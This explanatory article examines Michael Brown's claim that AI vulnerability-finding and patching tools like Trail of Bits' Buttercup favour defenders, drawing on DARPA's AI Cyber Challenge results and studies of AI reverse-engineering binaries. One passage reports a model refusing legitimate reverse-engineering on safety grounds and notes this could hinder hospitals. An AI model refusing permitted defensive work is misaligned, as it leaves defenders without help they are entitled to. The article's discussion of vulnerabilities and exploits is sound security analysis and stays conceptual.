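# Michael Brown on whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

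## What does Michael Brown say about AI, attackers and defenders?

In cybersecurity, the offense–defense balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending computer systems relatively easier or cheaper. AI tools that read, test and rewrite programs could shift it either way, because attackers and defenders both start by finding the same flaws. Michael Brown, who builds such tools professionally, hopes they will favour defenders, and in August 2025 he said that an old promise to defenders had finally been fulfilled.

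Brown is a principal security engineer at Trail of Bits, a security research firm that works for the US government and commercial clients, and he leads its AI security research team. After a computer science degree, he flew helicopters for the US Army for about eight years, then went to Georgia Tech for a doctorate. By 2019 he was working on his first programme for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as he recounts in OpenSSF's *Buttercup’s Hybrid Approach* (2026), a podcast interview. He was lead designer of Buttercup, a cyber reasoning system (software that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help). It took second place and won $3 million in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ended in August 2025. His public record consists of a few policy papers, blog posts and interviews, mostly about how to build these systems rather than who benefits from them.

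### One flaw from start to finish

Suppose a program sets aside room in memory for a user name of 64 characters, then copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not. Someone who types 300 characters overwrites whatever sits next in memory, and the program probably crashes. An input that triggers the flaw is called a proof of vulnerability because it shows that the flaw is real. A skilled attacker can choose the extra characters so that the machine runs them as instructions. That input is an exploit. The patch is a line or two of code that rejects any name over 64 characters.

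The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers do not know about it. Once they disclose it and publish a patch, it becomes a known vulnerability, and it stays dangerous on every machine that has not been patched. The programmers wrote the faulty line in source code, the text that people read and edit, but they usually ship users a binary, the machine-readable form.

The conventional tool for finding such a bug is a fuzzer, which runs the program on many generated inputs and records which ones crash it. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code, can instead read the source code, guess where a check is missing and write the line that adds it. In Unsupervised Learning's *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* (2025), Brown gives the missing bounds check as his example of a "dead obvious" bug. He says older tools can patch bugs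 this simple by matching patterns, but no such tools exist for stranger bugs.

### Why the attacker starts ahead

In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), Brown starts from an old complaint in cybersecurity that defenders must "defend everywhere all the time", while attackers need to be right in only one place at one time.

If a company's software contains 100 exploitable flaws and its engineers find and fix each one with 99% reliability, the chance that they fix them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An attacker who needs only one flaw would therefore have at least one to find about 63% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Brown is fond of this kind of calculation. In Afghanistan he used to ask junior pilots what loss rate they would accept, and they would say about 1% per flight. The unit had ten helicopters, and at five flights a day that rate would mean losing about 18 in a year.

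Searching also costs the defender more, because the defender has to search all of the code while the attacker can stop after finding a flaw. Experts who can do this work are scarce. When Trail of Bits (2024) introduced Buttercup, its chief executive, Dan Guido, said there was "just too much code to look through" and that the number of security engineers had not kept pace. Brown similarly argued that year that conventional methods of finding and fixing bugs were yielding diminishing returns and that there were too few specialists, according to *Inside DEF CON*, Trail of Bits' summary of the interview.

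Cheap automation could offset this, even though attackers can buy it too, because it could let defenders search for every flaw, which they could never afford before. An attacker with months to spend could already afford to hunt for one good flaw. If a search takes some hours of computing instead of weeks of an expert's time, the defender can search everything, and attackers lose each patched flaw wherever people install the patch. Brown's word for all this is "scale". In April 2026, the Linux news site LWN (2026) carried a fuller version in someone else's statement about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model: closing the gap between what machines and humans can find "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage by making all discoveries cheap".

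That reasoning relies on the unstated assumption that the stock of flaws can run down. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review written partly at the US standards agency NIST, treats this as an open question. Earlier researchers found no clear depletion in mature software, but they did see flaws decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

### "Finally delivered on"

Brown made his strongest claim at DEF CON, the hacker conference where DARPA announced the AIxCC winners, and DARPA published it in a podcast on 22 September 2025. He said AI had long promised defenders the scale they needed to tip the balance back, and "today that promise was finally delivered on". He said the teams had shown they could find and patch real-world vulnerabilities at scale, at a price "reasonable for virtually any organization to invest in".

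The argument depends on all four. A tool that finds flaws nobody has time to fix leaves the maintainer with a longer list of unfixed flaws. If a tool finds and fixes only a few flaws, however well, attackers will target the rest of the code. And if only large companies could afford the tools, attackers would turn to hospitals, small suppliers and the volunteer projects that everyone's software depends on.

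Brown's evidence for the first three points was the competition. For the fourth, the price, he could also point to software that people could download. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), a post he wrote that August, describes a version that runs on a laptop with 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of free disk space. The user pays an outside company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the LLM and can cap the bill. On a sample program with a deliberately inserted flaw, Buttercup finds and patches the flaw in under ten minutes. This is decent evidence that the computing is affordable. We learn little from it about how many hours maintainers spend reviewing and releasing a machine's patch, and Brown's four points don't cover whether users then install it.

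Brown was speaking as a prizewinner on the day of the prize, in the sponsor's own podcast, so it is fair to make some allowance for the mood. But his claim is also narrower than it sounds. The promise he describes is one of scale, and his next sentence, which begins "We've finally shown that we can", is about what the technology can do. He did not say that defenders had pulled ahead or when they would.

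### The view from 2023

Two years earlier, Brown had a low opinion of LLMs, the kind of AI that later wrote Buttercup's patches. In July 2023 he and Heidy Khlaaf, then Trail of Bits' director of machine-learning assurance, responded to a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for advice on a national AI strategy. *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI* called LLMs "ultimately poorly suited for vulnerability discovery and remediation", particularly for new flaws.

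Brown and Khlaaf explained that LLMs are made for natural language, and that source code differs from it, however readable it looks. The models seemed able to spot vulnerabilities because their training data included many articles describing them. On programs that were neither public nor discussed online, Brown and Khlaaf wrote, accuracy was "on par with or below random guessing". They concluded that the apparent skill was probably memorisation.

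The inference was reasonable, since memorisation would produce a skill that disappears on unfamiliar material, but the evidence on the page was thin. The random-guessing claim has no figures or citation, and the nearest support is a March 2023 Trail of Bits blog post about Codex and GPT-4 failing to beat humans at auditing smart contracts, the programs that run on blockchains.

Brown and Khlaaf were not sceptical of AI in general. They preferred graph-based models, which represent a program as a network of operations and the connections between them, closer to how software is really built. Research under DARPA programmes had shown scanners of this type beating traditional ones on certain classes of vulnerability. They wanted security teams to run such models alongside existing tools: conventional analysis would cover cases where training data was scarce, and AI would take on the loosely defined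 problems that conventional analysis handles badly. So the hope that AI would give defenders scale was already there in 2023, resting on a different sort of AI. (The same document also warned that attackers might use specialised models against known vulnerabilities.)

Later results have made the verdict on LLMs out of date. Lbath and colleagues trace the change through reports on real software. In 2024 LLMs mostly carried out single steps in pipelines that humans had designed. By May 2025 maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by an agent called RepoAudit. A year later independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Mythos Preview, which by then was finding flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. In October 2026 a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, got 94.5% of its reports right on a production codebase.

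These percentages are the share of delivered reports that were correct. They don't measure how many flaws the systems missed. Still, guessing could not have produced them, and the systems could not have found the zero-days by remembering published write-ups, because none existed.

### What he changed his mind about

Brown became less sceptical of AI during AIxCC. He told OpenSSF that at one point he expected the competition to rely too heavily on AI and fail, letting him say he had told everyone so. "I kind of had to convert myself along the way", he said. LLMs were much better than he had expected at writing patches and generating inputs to speed up the fuzzer, and he told Unsupervised Learning that he left with "a bit of a healthier respect" for them.

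Brown thus withdrew about half of the 2023 verdict. He had changed his mind about whether models can fix flaws, but much less about whether they can find them by reading code. In the same August 2025 interview he says that models look at source code "in a really shallow way", as if it were natural language, which is close to what he and Khlaaf had written. He described an unpublished test in which his colleague Artem Dinaburg took code that had been mathematically proved correct and asked an LLM several hundred times where the vulnerability was. The LLM invented one every time. Asking whether there was a vulnerability helped only somewhat.

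This remaining doubt was already becoming outdated when Brown voiced it, given RepoAudit's results three months earlier. Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026 agents could both find flaws and prove them as reliably as an expert, even with freely downloadable models. The worry about memorisation has held up better. Brown told OpenSSF that patching open-source programs was to some degree an easier version of the problem, because that code was in the models' training data.

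His preference for mixing AI with conventional analysis did not change. In *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the slides for the team's DEF CON talk, Trail of Bits advises engineers to break the problem down and use the best technique for each piece. In Buttercup, a fuzzer produces the crashing input, helped by an LLM that suggests promising places to start. LLMs write a patch only after the system has proved that the flaw exists, so Buttercup doesn't rely on a model to determine whether there is anything to fix. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), an outside study of the contest, also found that the team used LLMs only where traditional tools fall short and avoided high-end reasoning models.

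Brown again argues from arithmetic. If a job takes 15 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 86% of the time. If ordinary code that does not make mistakes handles 12 of those steps, the figure rises to 97%. The arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on the error rate per step and on whether the system can notice and repair its own errors, and both have improved a good deal since. The 2026 results do not refute his design preference. Lbath and colleagues rate how much work a human still has to do, so an agent that runs a fuzzer by itself counts as fully automatic.

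### Since then

No statement from 2026 has been found in which Brown repeats or qualifies his DEF CON claim. The OpenSSF interview was published in February 2026, but he says in it that Buttercup has been out for about a month, which dates the recording to around September 2025. He does not return in the interview to whether AI has shifted the balance between attackers and defenders. As of August 2026, Trail of Bits listed no blog post by him later than the Buttercup release.

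His colleagues have said more, speaking for themselves. Guido (2026), in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, reports that the number of bugs found per week rose from 15 to 200 on some engagements, and that the bottleneck is now judging which bugs matter. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes six months in which AI agents built conventional tools from scratch for one audit, including a decompiler, a static analysis engine and a formal mathematical model of the software. The tools found real problems, one of which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. This is still a hybrid of LLMs and conventional tools, but the agents wrote the tools, whereas engineers built Buttercup's and fitted the LLMs into them.

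## What did the AI Cyber Challenge show about automatic patching?

Brown's evidence for his DEF CON claim came from the AIxCC final, which began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Seven cyber reasoning systems, narrowed down from 42 entries, worked on open-source software without human help.

The organisers hid 63 flaws in 24 real projects written in C or Java, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They split the code into 48 scored challenges. In some, the flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the system had 12 hours. In others, the organisers supplied a recent change to the code, and the system had six hours to work out what the change had broken. Up to eight challenges ran at once, according to the winning team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

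DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) offered up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability and up to 6 for a patch. Systems could also earn a point for correctly judging whether another tool's bug report was right, and a larger bonus for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report about the same flaw. Slow submissions lost up to half their value. To penalise wrong submissions, DARPA multiplied a team's total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its score, but one that was right 20% of the time lost 41%.

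A patch can easily stop a crash by blocking the one input that caused it, without fixing the bug. DARPA therefore tested each patch against the crashing inputs found by all the teams and the organisers, and ran the software project's functional tests. It also banned what it called "Superman defenses", such as deleting every call that frees memory to fix a bug that frees the same memory twice.

### What Trail of Bits asked for in 2024

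Trail of Bits had objected to DARPA's draft format in January 2024, in *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format*. The company wrote the post as "we", so the views in it are not Brown's alone, though he led the team that was about to compete.

DARPA's sample challenge put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. The company worried about memorisation, as Brown and Khlaaf had in 2023, and warned that LLM-based systems that scored well on such flaws would "likely struggle when used outside the competition". It asked DARPA not to reuse flaws disclosed before the models were trained. It also wanted at least 65% of challenges to use projects kept secret beforehand, so that teams could not tune their tools to them, and the scoring to consider whether patches slowed a program down.

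DARPA was more secretive than the company had asked it to be and disclosed none of the final's projects in advance. But it drew them from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public service for fuzzing open-source software, so teams could prepare for the pool of possible projects. Five of the seven teams arrived with test inputs they had collected beforehand, but Buttercup's team did not.

Accounts of the flaws themselves conflict. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) describes them as often being historic vulnerabilities that the organisers had put back. Zhang and colleagues, in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, report that the organisers made most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, specifically to keep them out of training data. Zhang and colleagues had the competition database and the organisers' design documents, while Trail of Bits was writing as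 a competitor with the round still running, so their account is the better evidence. (They are not disinterested either. The authors include members of three competing teams, the winners among them, and staff of the company that ran the contest.)

DARPA also barred custom models that worked as lookup tables of known flaws. It did not score the speed of patched programs, but said it was considering unscored recognition for patches that had little effect on performance.

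### One flaw through Buttercup

Suppose the program that copies a user name without checking its length is a server, and the organisers give it to Buttercup along with a harness, a small program that feeds input to one part of the server. Buttercup builds the server with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. It also indexes the source code so that LLMs can look up functions and data types.

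A fuzzer working alone would send scrambled bytes, and the server would reject most of them as malformed before it ever read a user name. So an LLM reads the code and writes a short Python program that generates well-formed login messages. Buttercup adds these to the fuzzer's pool, and the fuzzer keeps altering them until one contains a 300-character name and the sanitizer stops the server. That message is the proof of vulnerability. (Another LLM task looks for flaws directly and tries to write the crashing input itself. The team's slides call it the most expensive of the input-writing tasks.)

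The fuzzer may find many crashes with the same cause. Buttercup groups them by stack trace, the list of functions that were running at the moment of the crash, and sends the patcher one problem instead of dozens. One LLM agent works out the root cause, another picks a strategy, and a third writes the new code, which in this example is a line that rejects names over 64 characters. Buttercup then rebuilds the server, replays up to 15 crashing inputs for each sanitizer, and runs the project's tests. If any of this fails, another agent studies the error and sends the work back for another attempt.

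Brown gave OpenSSF practical reasons for dividing the work this way. He said LLMs "aren't great" at finding a crashing input by reading code, or at writing an input that reaches a chosen point in a program. Fuzzers are good at both, but they are slow and find many bugs that are not vulnerabilities, so he used LLMs to guide them. For patching, there was no good conventional tool to use instead of an LLM.

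Judging by the final, Brown was right that fuzzers are good at finding flaws, but he probably underrated LLMs. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on each flaw for up to six hours, it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have stricter formats. Six of the seven competing systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers credit mostly to LLMs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* describes two teams that relied on LLMs to find flaws far more than Brown did. One of them, Fuzzing Brain, found as many flaws as Buttercup, and the other, Theori, found more.

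### Why the patches were better than he expected

Brown told OpenSSF that the patch rate surprised him in both the semifinal and the final. He calls the patcher the project's biggest success and attributes that mostly to the small size of its tasks. He said a junior developer asked to build a whole application will probably produce a mess, but can usually fix a bug. Asking a model to find, prove and fix a flaw without a single mistake was "way too much to ask", he said. Buttercup gave its agents small tasks, tools for looking up code, and checks on what they wrote.

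Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and a small agent taken from the winning entry. They gave both systems the crash report and a working proof for each of the 63 flaws. Claude Code correctly patched 33 and the small agent 31. Human reviewers rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the small agent's. Some of the rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours at the edges wrong.

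Buttercup submitted 24 patches that counted, and 5 of them (21%) were wrong. That error rate is much lower than the simpler systems', but still high enough that someone needs to review the patches carefully. The difference fits Brown's view that the checks around a model matter as much as the model, but the comparison is imperfect because the systems did not patch the same set of flaws and nobody tested Buttercup's parts separately.

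### The pooled results

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of all the flaws and 80% of those found). These are the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally counted 70 inserted flaws, and the older rates of 77% found and 61% patched still circulate. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

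At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the vulnerabilities and patched 25%. Some of the improvement came from better systems and better models, and some from larger budgets. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) reports resources of $1,000 or more for each challenge in the finals, compared with $100 in the semifinal.

A pooled rate counts a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. If seven systems each found a random 30% of the flaws, together they would find about 92%, although each of them missed most. The results for each team, from Zhang and colleagues' data, look like this:

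| Team | Flaws found | Correct patches | Share of patches correct | Spending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 | 105.0 |
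| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 | 9.6 |

The best single system therefore found at most 68% of the planted flaws and patched at most 49%. Buttercup found at most 44% and patched at most 30%. These are upper bounds because the counts may include a few real flaws that the organisers had not planted. A defender could get the pooled rate by running all seven systems, since every team had to publish its code, but would have to pay to run them all.

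DARPA reports an average cost of $152 per "competition task". Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office behind the contest, described this as $152 per "successful task" in DARPA's podcast, which cannot be right if all the spending counts. The teams spent about $355,000 in total and made roughly 430 correct submissions of all kinds. That is more than $800 per correct submission, or about $3,600 per correct patch. Brown's claim that the price is reasonable for virtually any organisation is harder to defend at $3,600 than at $152, although $3,600 may still be cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time.

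### Buttercup's share

Buttercup's own figure is lower, at about $2,100 per correct patch. It spent $18,500 on computing and $21,100 on LLMs, together less than a third of its budget. The team's slides list OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the patcher's preferred model, and Buttercup spent only about $600 with OpenAI, against $20,600 with Anthropic. If the patcher kept to that model, nearly all the LLM money went on finding flaws and very little on patching them.

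Buttercup finished second because it was cautious about submitting patches. Theori was ahead before penalties, but it had submitted patches for flaws it could not prove, and many of its submissions were wrong. It lost 16.3 points in penalties and finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Trail of Bits (2025) was also proud that Buttercup had produced both the longest patch of the contest, at more than 300 lines, and a successful one-line patch, though maintainers may prefer the shorter one.

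Buttercup might have done better, because it scored little after the third of the final's seven phases. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was Wireshark, a very large project whose compiled test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space. In an earlier practice round, a filename-length problem had stopped Buttercup after 3 of 18 challenges, but it succeeded on all 18 when the team later reran the round. So the final score understates how good Buttercup was at finding and fixing flaws. But the failure in the final also counts against Brown's claim that the technology works at scale, since the size of a project probably caused it. Team Atlanta's system, by contrast, kept scoring through all seven phases.

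The version that competed ran across many machines, and Brown accepts that most people could not use it. In the month before DEF CON, his team built the laptop version, which users can scale up if they have the hardware. He told OpenSSF that an LLM account with $100 to spend is enough for a live demonstration, and that the company would set aside a significant part of its $3 million prize for maintenance. The large version found the 28 flaws and produced the 19 patches, in a much harder test than a sample program with one planted flaw.

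### How hard was the test?

About half of the inserted flaws could each be handled with a single standard technique. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied such techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. A few of the flaws were backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag", and the correct patch was to delete them.

The systems also often had a rough location to search, because 30 of the 63 flaws came with a code change of between 163 and 1,407 lines. This is a fair imitation of checking new code before a project accepts it, but not of finding an old flaw somewhere in Wireshark's 4.9 million lines.

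The competition also counted a flaw only if an input sent through a harness could cause a crash, and the organisers did not score five challenges that lacked harnesses. Real projects often have no harness for the part that matters, so someone has to write one. Some serious flaws also never cause a crash. For example, a billing site can show one customer another customer's invoices without crashing.

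Brown conceded that the models had already been trained on the projects' code. Making new flaws by hand solves only part of this problem, because the organisers planted them in public code. A model that had memorised the original could sometimes fix a flaw by restoring that code. DARPA forbade teams to compare a challenge with their own copy of the project, but it had no way to remove memorised code from an LLM.

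Real flaws avoid this difficulty because there is no clean original for a model to have memorised. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 18 zero-days and supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects, with patches for 12, a rate of 48% compared with 80% for inserted flaws. The numbers are small and the real flaws may have been harder, but the lower figure is probably the better starting point for predicting how such a system will do on one's own code.

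### After the contest

DARPA then set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software, with up to $200,000 for each team. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The teams first had to adapt their systems to find real flaws instead of synthetic ones, handle a wider range of inputs, and write reports for people instead of a scoring program.

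So the company's 2024 warning that such systems would struggle outside the competition looks too pessimistic, at least about finding flaws. Brown also told Cybersecurity Dive that automated tools can now "push their boundaries more" as AI gets better at understanding context. The site was describing logic bugs, which are faulty code that conventional tools would not flag. AIxCC was a narrow test in this area because it relied on crashes.

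There is much less evidence about the patches. Neither DARPA nor the teams appear to have published a count of how many patches maintainers accepted. The closest evidence is a remark in OpenSSF's *From Skepticism to Success* (2026) by Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, that some teams had documented patches "nearly identical" to what the maintainer committed. This is encouraging, but he was picking out successes from his own programme and gave no total. The missing count matters because of Buttercup's error rate in the final. If one patch in five is wrong after passing the system's own tests, the maintainer has to review every patch.

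## Does access to source code give defenders an advantage?

Every system in AIxCC worked from source code. For most commercial software, only the owner has the source code and an outsider usually has just the binary, so AI might favour defenders even if both sides used the same models. The owner can let an LLM read the code, rebuild the program with sanitizers to catch memory errors, then write a patch and test it.

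An LLM reading the source code of the server that copies a user name without checking its length might see a variable called "username" with room for 64 characters, then the unchecked copy. Vendors usually strip such names from the binary, which also lacks the programmers' comments. An outsider can run the binary through a decompiler, which reconstructs something resembling source code, but the result shows a copy from one unnamed place to another. The LLM first has to reverse engineer the code, which here means working out that it is a login routine and how much room there is for the name.

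An attacker doesn't need to do everything the owner can, though, and has no use for a patch or a test suite. The owner's advantage in finding flaws is therefore roughly as large as the gap between how well AI reads source code and how well it reads binaries. If that gap closes, the owner will still find it easier to fix the flaws.

Brown does not appear to have made this argument. When he told DARPA that AI could tip the balance towards defenders, he gave scale as the reason and did not mention who can see the code. But his work is relevant to the argument, because Buttercup is the kind of tool that the owner of the code would use.

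### Open-source software

AIxCC can't show whether private access to code helps, because it has no binary-only result to compare with. The projects were also open source, so outside the competition an attacker can download the same code, rebuild it with the same sanitizers and run Buttercup on it.

Maintainers can still get a head start by running such a tool on each proposed change before they accept it, so that any flaw it finds never reaches users. AIxCC gives this idea some support, since about half the flaws in its final came with a recent code change. But the head start comes from acting early, so a maintainer who doesn't run the tool has no advantage over an attacker who does.

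### Closed-source software

The argument that access to source code favours defenders is strongest when only the owner has the code. Brown told OpenSSF that "we want this to be used on closed source code too", but he did not claim that using the tool on closed source code would give defenders an advantage over attackers.

Companies would probably get less out of Buttercup on their private code than the AIxCC results imply, because the models had seen the competition's projects in training but have not seen that code. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, measured how much familiarity can help, although they tested reverse engineering, not patching. They gave two OpenAI models eight builds of a variant of the public program gzip, with about 200 lines changed. Both models solved every build, at $2 to $3 and about ten minutes each. On a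 large compression program written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three. Each attempt cost $24 to $31 and took over an hour and a half.

Attackers also lose that familiarity when the code is entirely private, but many commercial products contain open-source libraries. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects those libraries to be among the most heavily attacked software, because flaws are easier to find in source code. Someone who finds a flaw in a public library can look for products that include it, so the owner's advantage covers only the code the owner wrote.

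Attackers were also exploiting software without its source code before AI was much help. Spence and colleagues calculate that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities came from vendors that do not release their source code. This shows that withholding source code doesn't keep attackers out, but not how much longer they needed without it.

### How well AI reads binaries

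Schneier treats whether AI can find flaws in closed-source products as an open question, but he believes the tools will "soon be good enough" to do it from a copy of the shipped product. That was already happening when he wrote in April 2026. Anthropic had reported that its Mythos Preview model could reverse-engineer closed-source software, and a month later three researchers at the University of Illinois published results on Windows.

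In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) looked for race conditions, which are flaws that appear when two requests overlap. In one Windows printing service, each request frees an old block of memory and stores the address of a new one. If two requests arrive together, one can free the block that the other is about to write to, which may let an attacker run code with the service's privileges. The decompiled code shows the address that the two requests share only as an unnamed value ten places into an object, and the agent has to notice that nothing stops both requests from using it at once.

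The researchers' agent, Slyp, found all 64 of the known vulnerable functions among 379, with two to four false alarms depending on the model. OpenAI's Codex found 61 with basic tools and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. Slyp's perfect score slightly overstates its performance because the list of 64 contains only flaws that one of these agents or another researcher had found, so nobody knows how many they all missed. The scores also use each agent's best run of three. Slyp also had Microsoft's public debug symbols, which restore many names but won't be available to outsiders for every product.

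Proving the flaws was harder. Slyp produced a working crash in at most 27 of 40 cases, and the other two agents produced none until the researchers gave them tools to run and debug their attempts. Slyp could not rebuild Windows with sanitizers, but it could switch on a Windows debugging feature that catches many of the same errors. *Veritas* (2026), which describes another system for binaries, also concludes that agents are more reliable when conventional analysis first gathers evidence and running the program then confirms the flaw. These findings seem to support Brown's preference for hybrid systems.

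Lee and colleagues have reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in bounties. Microsoft had the source code, but outsiders found these flaws first. Lee and colleagues don't say whether Microsoft had searched the same code with similar agents, so we can't treat this as a fair comparison. It does show that having the source code gives a company little advantage if it doesn't search it for flaws.

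*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison in October. Nine models reverse-engineered two small programs and received scores out of 7 for their understanding. In one version, a model that asked for a decompiled function got the original source code instead. The average score rose by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other.

The change was not statistically significant for the three leading proprietary models. But two of them, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, already averaged at least 6 out of 7 from the binary and had little room to improve, so this is weak evidence that source code no longer helps. From the binary alone, those two and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did about as well as the ten best of 48 human analysts. These three models took about 11 minutes on average, while the humans took between 47 and 75.

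Spence and colleagues tested larger programs. Experts wrote 19 of them from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, and turned them into 262 binaries. An agent had to prove that it understood a binary by doing six tasks, such as speaking its network protocol or decoding its files. These are the results for three OpenAI models, counting only attempts that could be graded:

| Model | Binaries fully solved | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per binary solved |
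|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | $17.80 | about $470 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | $42.50 | about $135 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | $13.50 | about $16 |

The last column divides the cost by the success rate. GPT-6 Astra's figure is somewhat too good, because it often refused the work on safety grounds and had no graded attempts on games or firmware. With safeguards off and no spending limit, it solved 99.2% of the binaries within four attempts, though a real user would still have to work out which attempt was right.

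An owner can make a binary harder to read by encrypting or scrambling it. The researchers' protections cut Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10 points, although each point cost 1.5 times as much.

None of these studies compares how many flaws an agent finds in the same large program with and without the source code, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. It probably depends a good deal on which model the attacker can use. For programs of this size, keeping the source private adds little protection against GPT-6 Astra, but it still adds a lot against a cheap model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which cost 50 cents per binary and fully solved 0.8% of them. If cheap models improve as fast as OpenAI's did, owners do not have long to search their code before attackers can search the binary.

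Very large programs may give defenders more time. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries and found that, depending on the group, the resulting code was too long in 1.9% to 39.1% of cases for a model that can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. The source code of a large program may also be too long.

Better reverse engineering also doesn't help an attacker who has no binary. Schneier expects companies to have AI write more programs for their own use, and outsiders generally won't have any code from these programs to analyse. He makes an exception for programs that people upload to shared libraries.

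### When the defender has only the binary

Hospitals and factories depend on many devices whose source code they have never seen. Manufacturers write firmware, the software built into a device, as source code but ship it as a binary. If the manufacturer stops supporting an old device, its owner knows no more about the code than an attacker who buys the same model second-hand.

Trail of Bits has worked on this problem with the US Department of Health and Human Services. In May 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company had built an entirely new system to analyse medical-device firmware. The reporter explains that AI struggles with binary code because it looks less like natural language than source code does, then quotes Trent Brunson, Trail of Bits' director of research and development, as saying that once the problem is solved "the world's our oyster".

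Brown said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities through strong partnerships with healthcare providers and their suppliers, though the article gives no number. The suppliers may matter a lot, since they are the ones likely to have the source code.

Progress on binaries should help these defenders for the same reason that it hurts the owners of closed-source software. In the tests by Spence and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on firmware, although there were only six firmware binaries. But GPT-6 Astra might refuse to help a hospital, because safeguards meant to stop attackers also hinder defenders who have to reverse-engineer a device.

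Once the flaw is found, the hospital still needs it fixed, but without source code nobody can simply add a length check and rebuild the program. Vanderbilt University (2024) described work, funded by the US health research agency ARPA-H, on patching such devices automatically. Trail of Bits is also building an automated repair system to supplement hospitals' limited IT staff, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. This may be the project that Brown described, but neither source says so. Axios reports that ARPA-H has put another $20 million into building on the AIxCC teams' technology and getting it into medical devices and other health systems.

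Schneier is less confident about patching than about finding flaws. He argues that patching software will be harder for AI that isn't part of the development process, and notes that some devices can't be patched at all. If defenders can find flaws in old software but can't reliably fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate on that software. As a fallback, he suggests using AI to inspect what is sent to a vulnerable device and block attacks before they arrive, which he considers valuable but less transformative than a patch.

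### Knowledge that isn't in the code

Source code is only part of what a defender knows. In *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?*, Daniel Miessler (2023), who later interviewed Brown for Unsupervised Learning, argues that the advantage goes to whoever understands the target best. A company knows what its applications do, who uses them and which systems matter most. An attacker has to piece this together from outside, and some of it, such as which server runs the payroll, can't be learned even by reading every binary perfectly.

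But Miessler thought attackers would benefit first. They could automate attacks straight away using public information, while defenders would need AI that understood a whole company, which did not exist in 2023. He guessed that the most capable organisations would have it in three to five years, so between mid-2026 and mid-2028, and that others would take much longer. Even then, only companies with such a system in place would have the advantage. Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, quoted this prediction and added "I agree". This is consistent with Schneier's view of binaries, because defenders can lose the advantage of private source code and still know more about their own networks.

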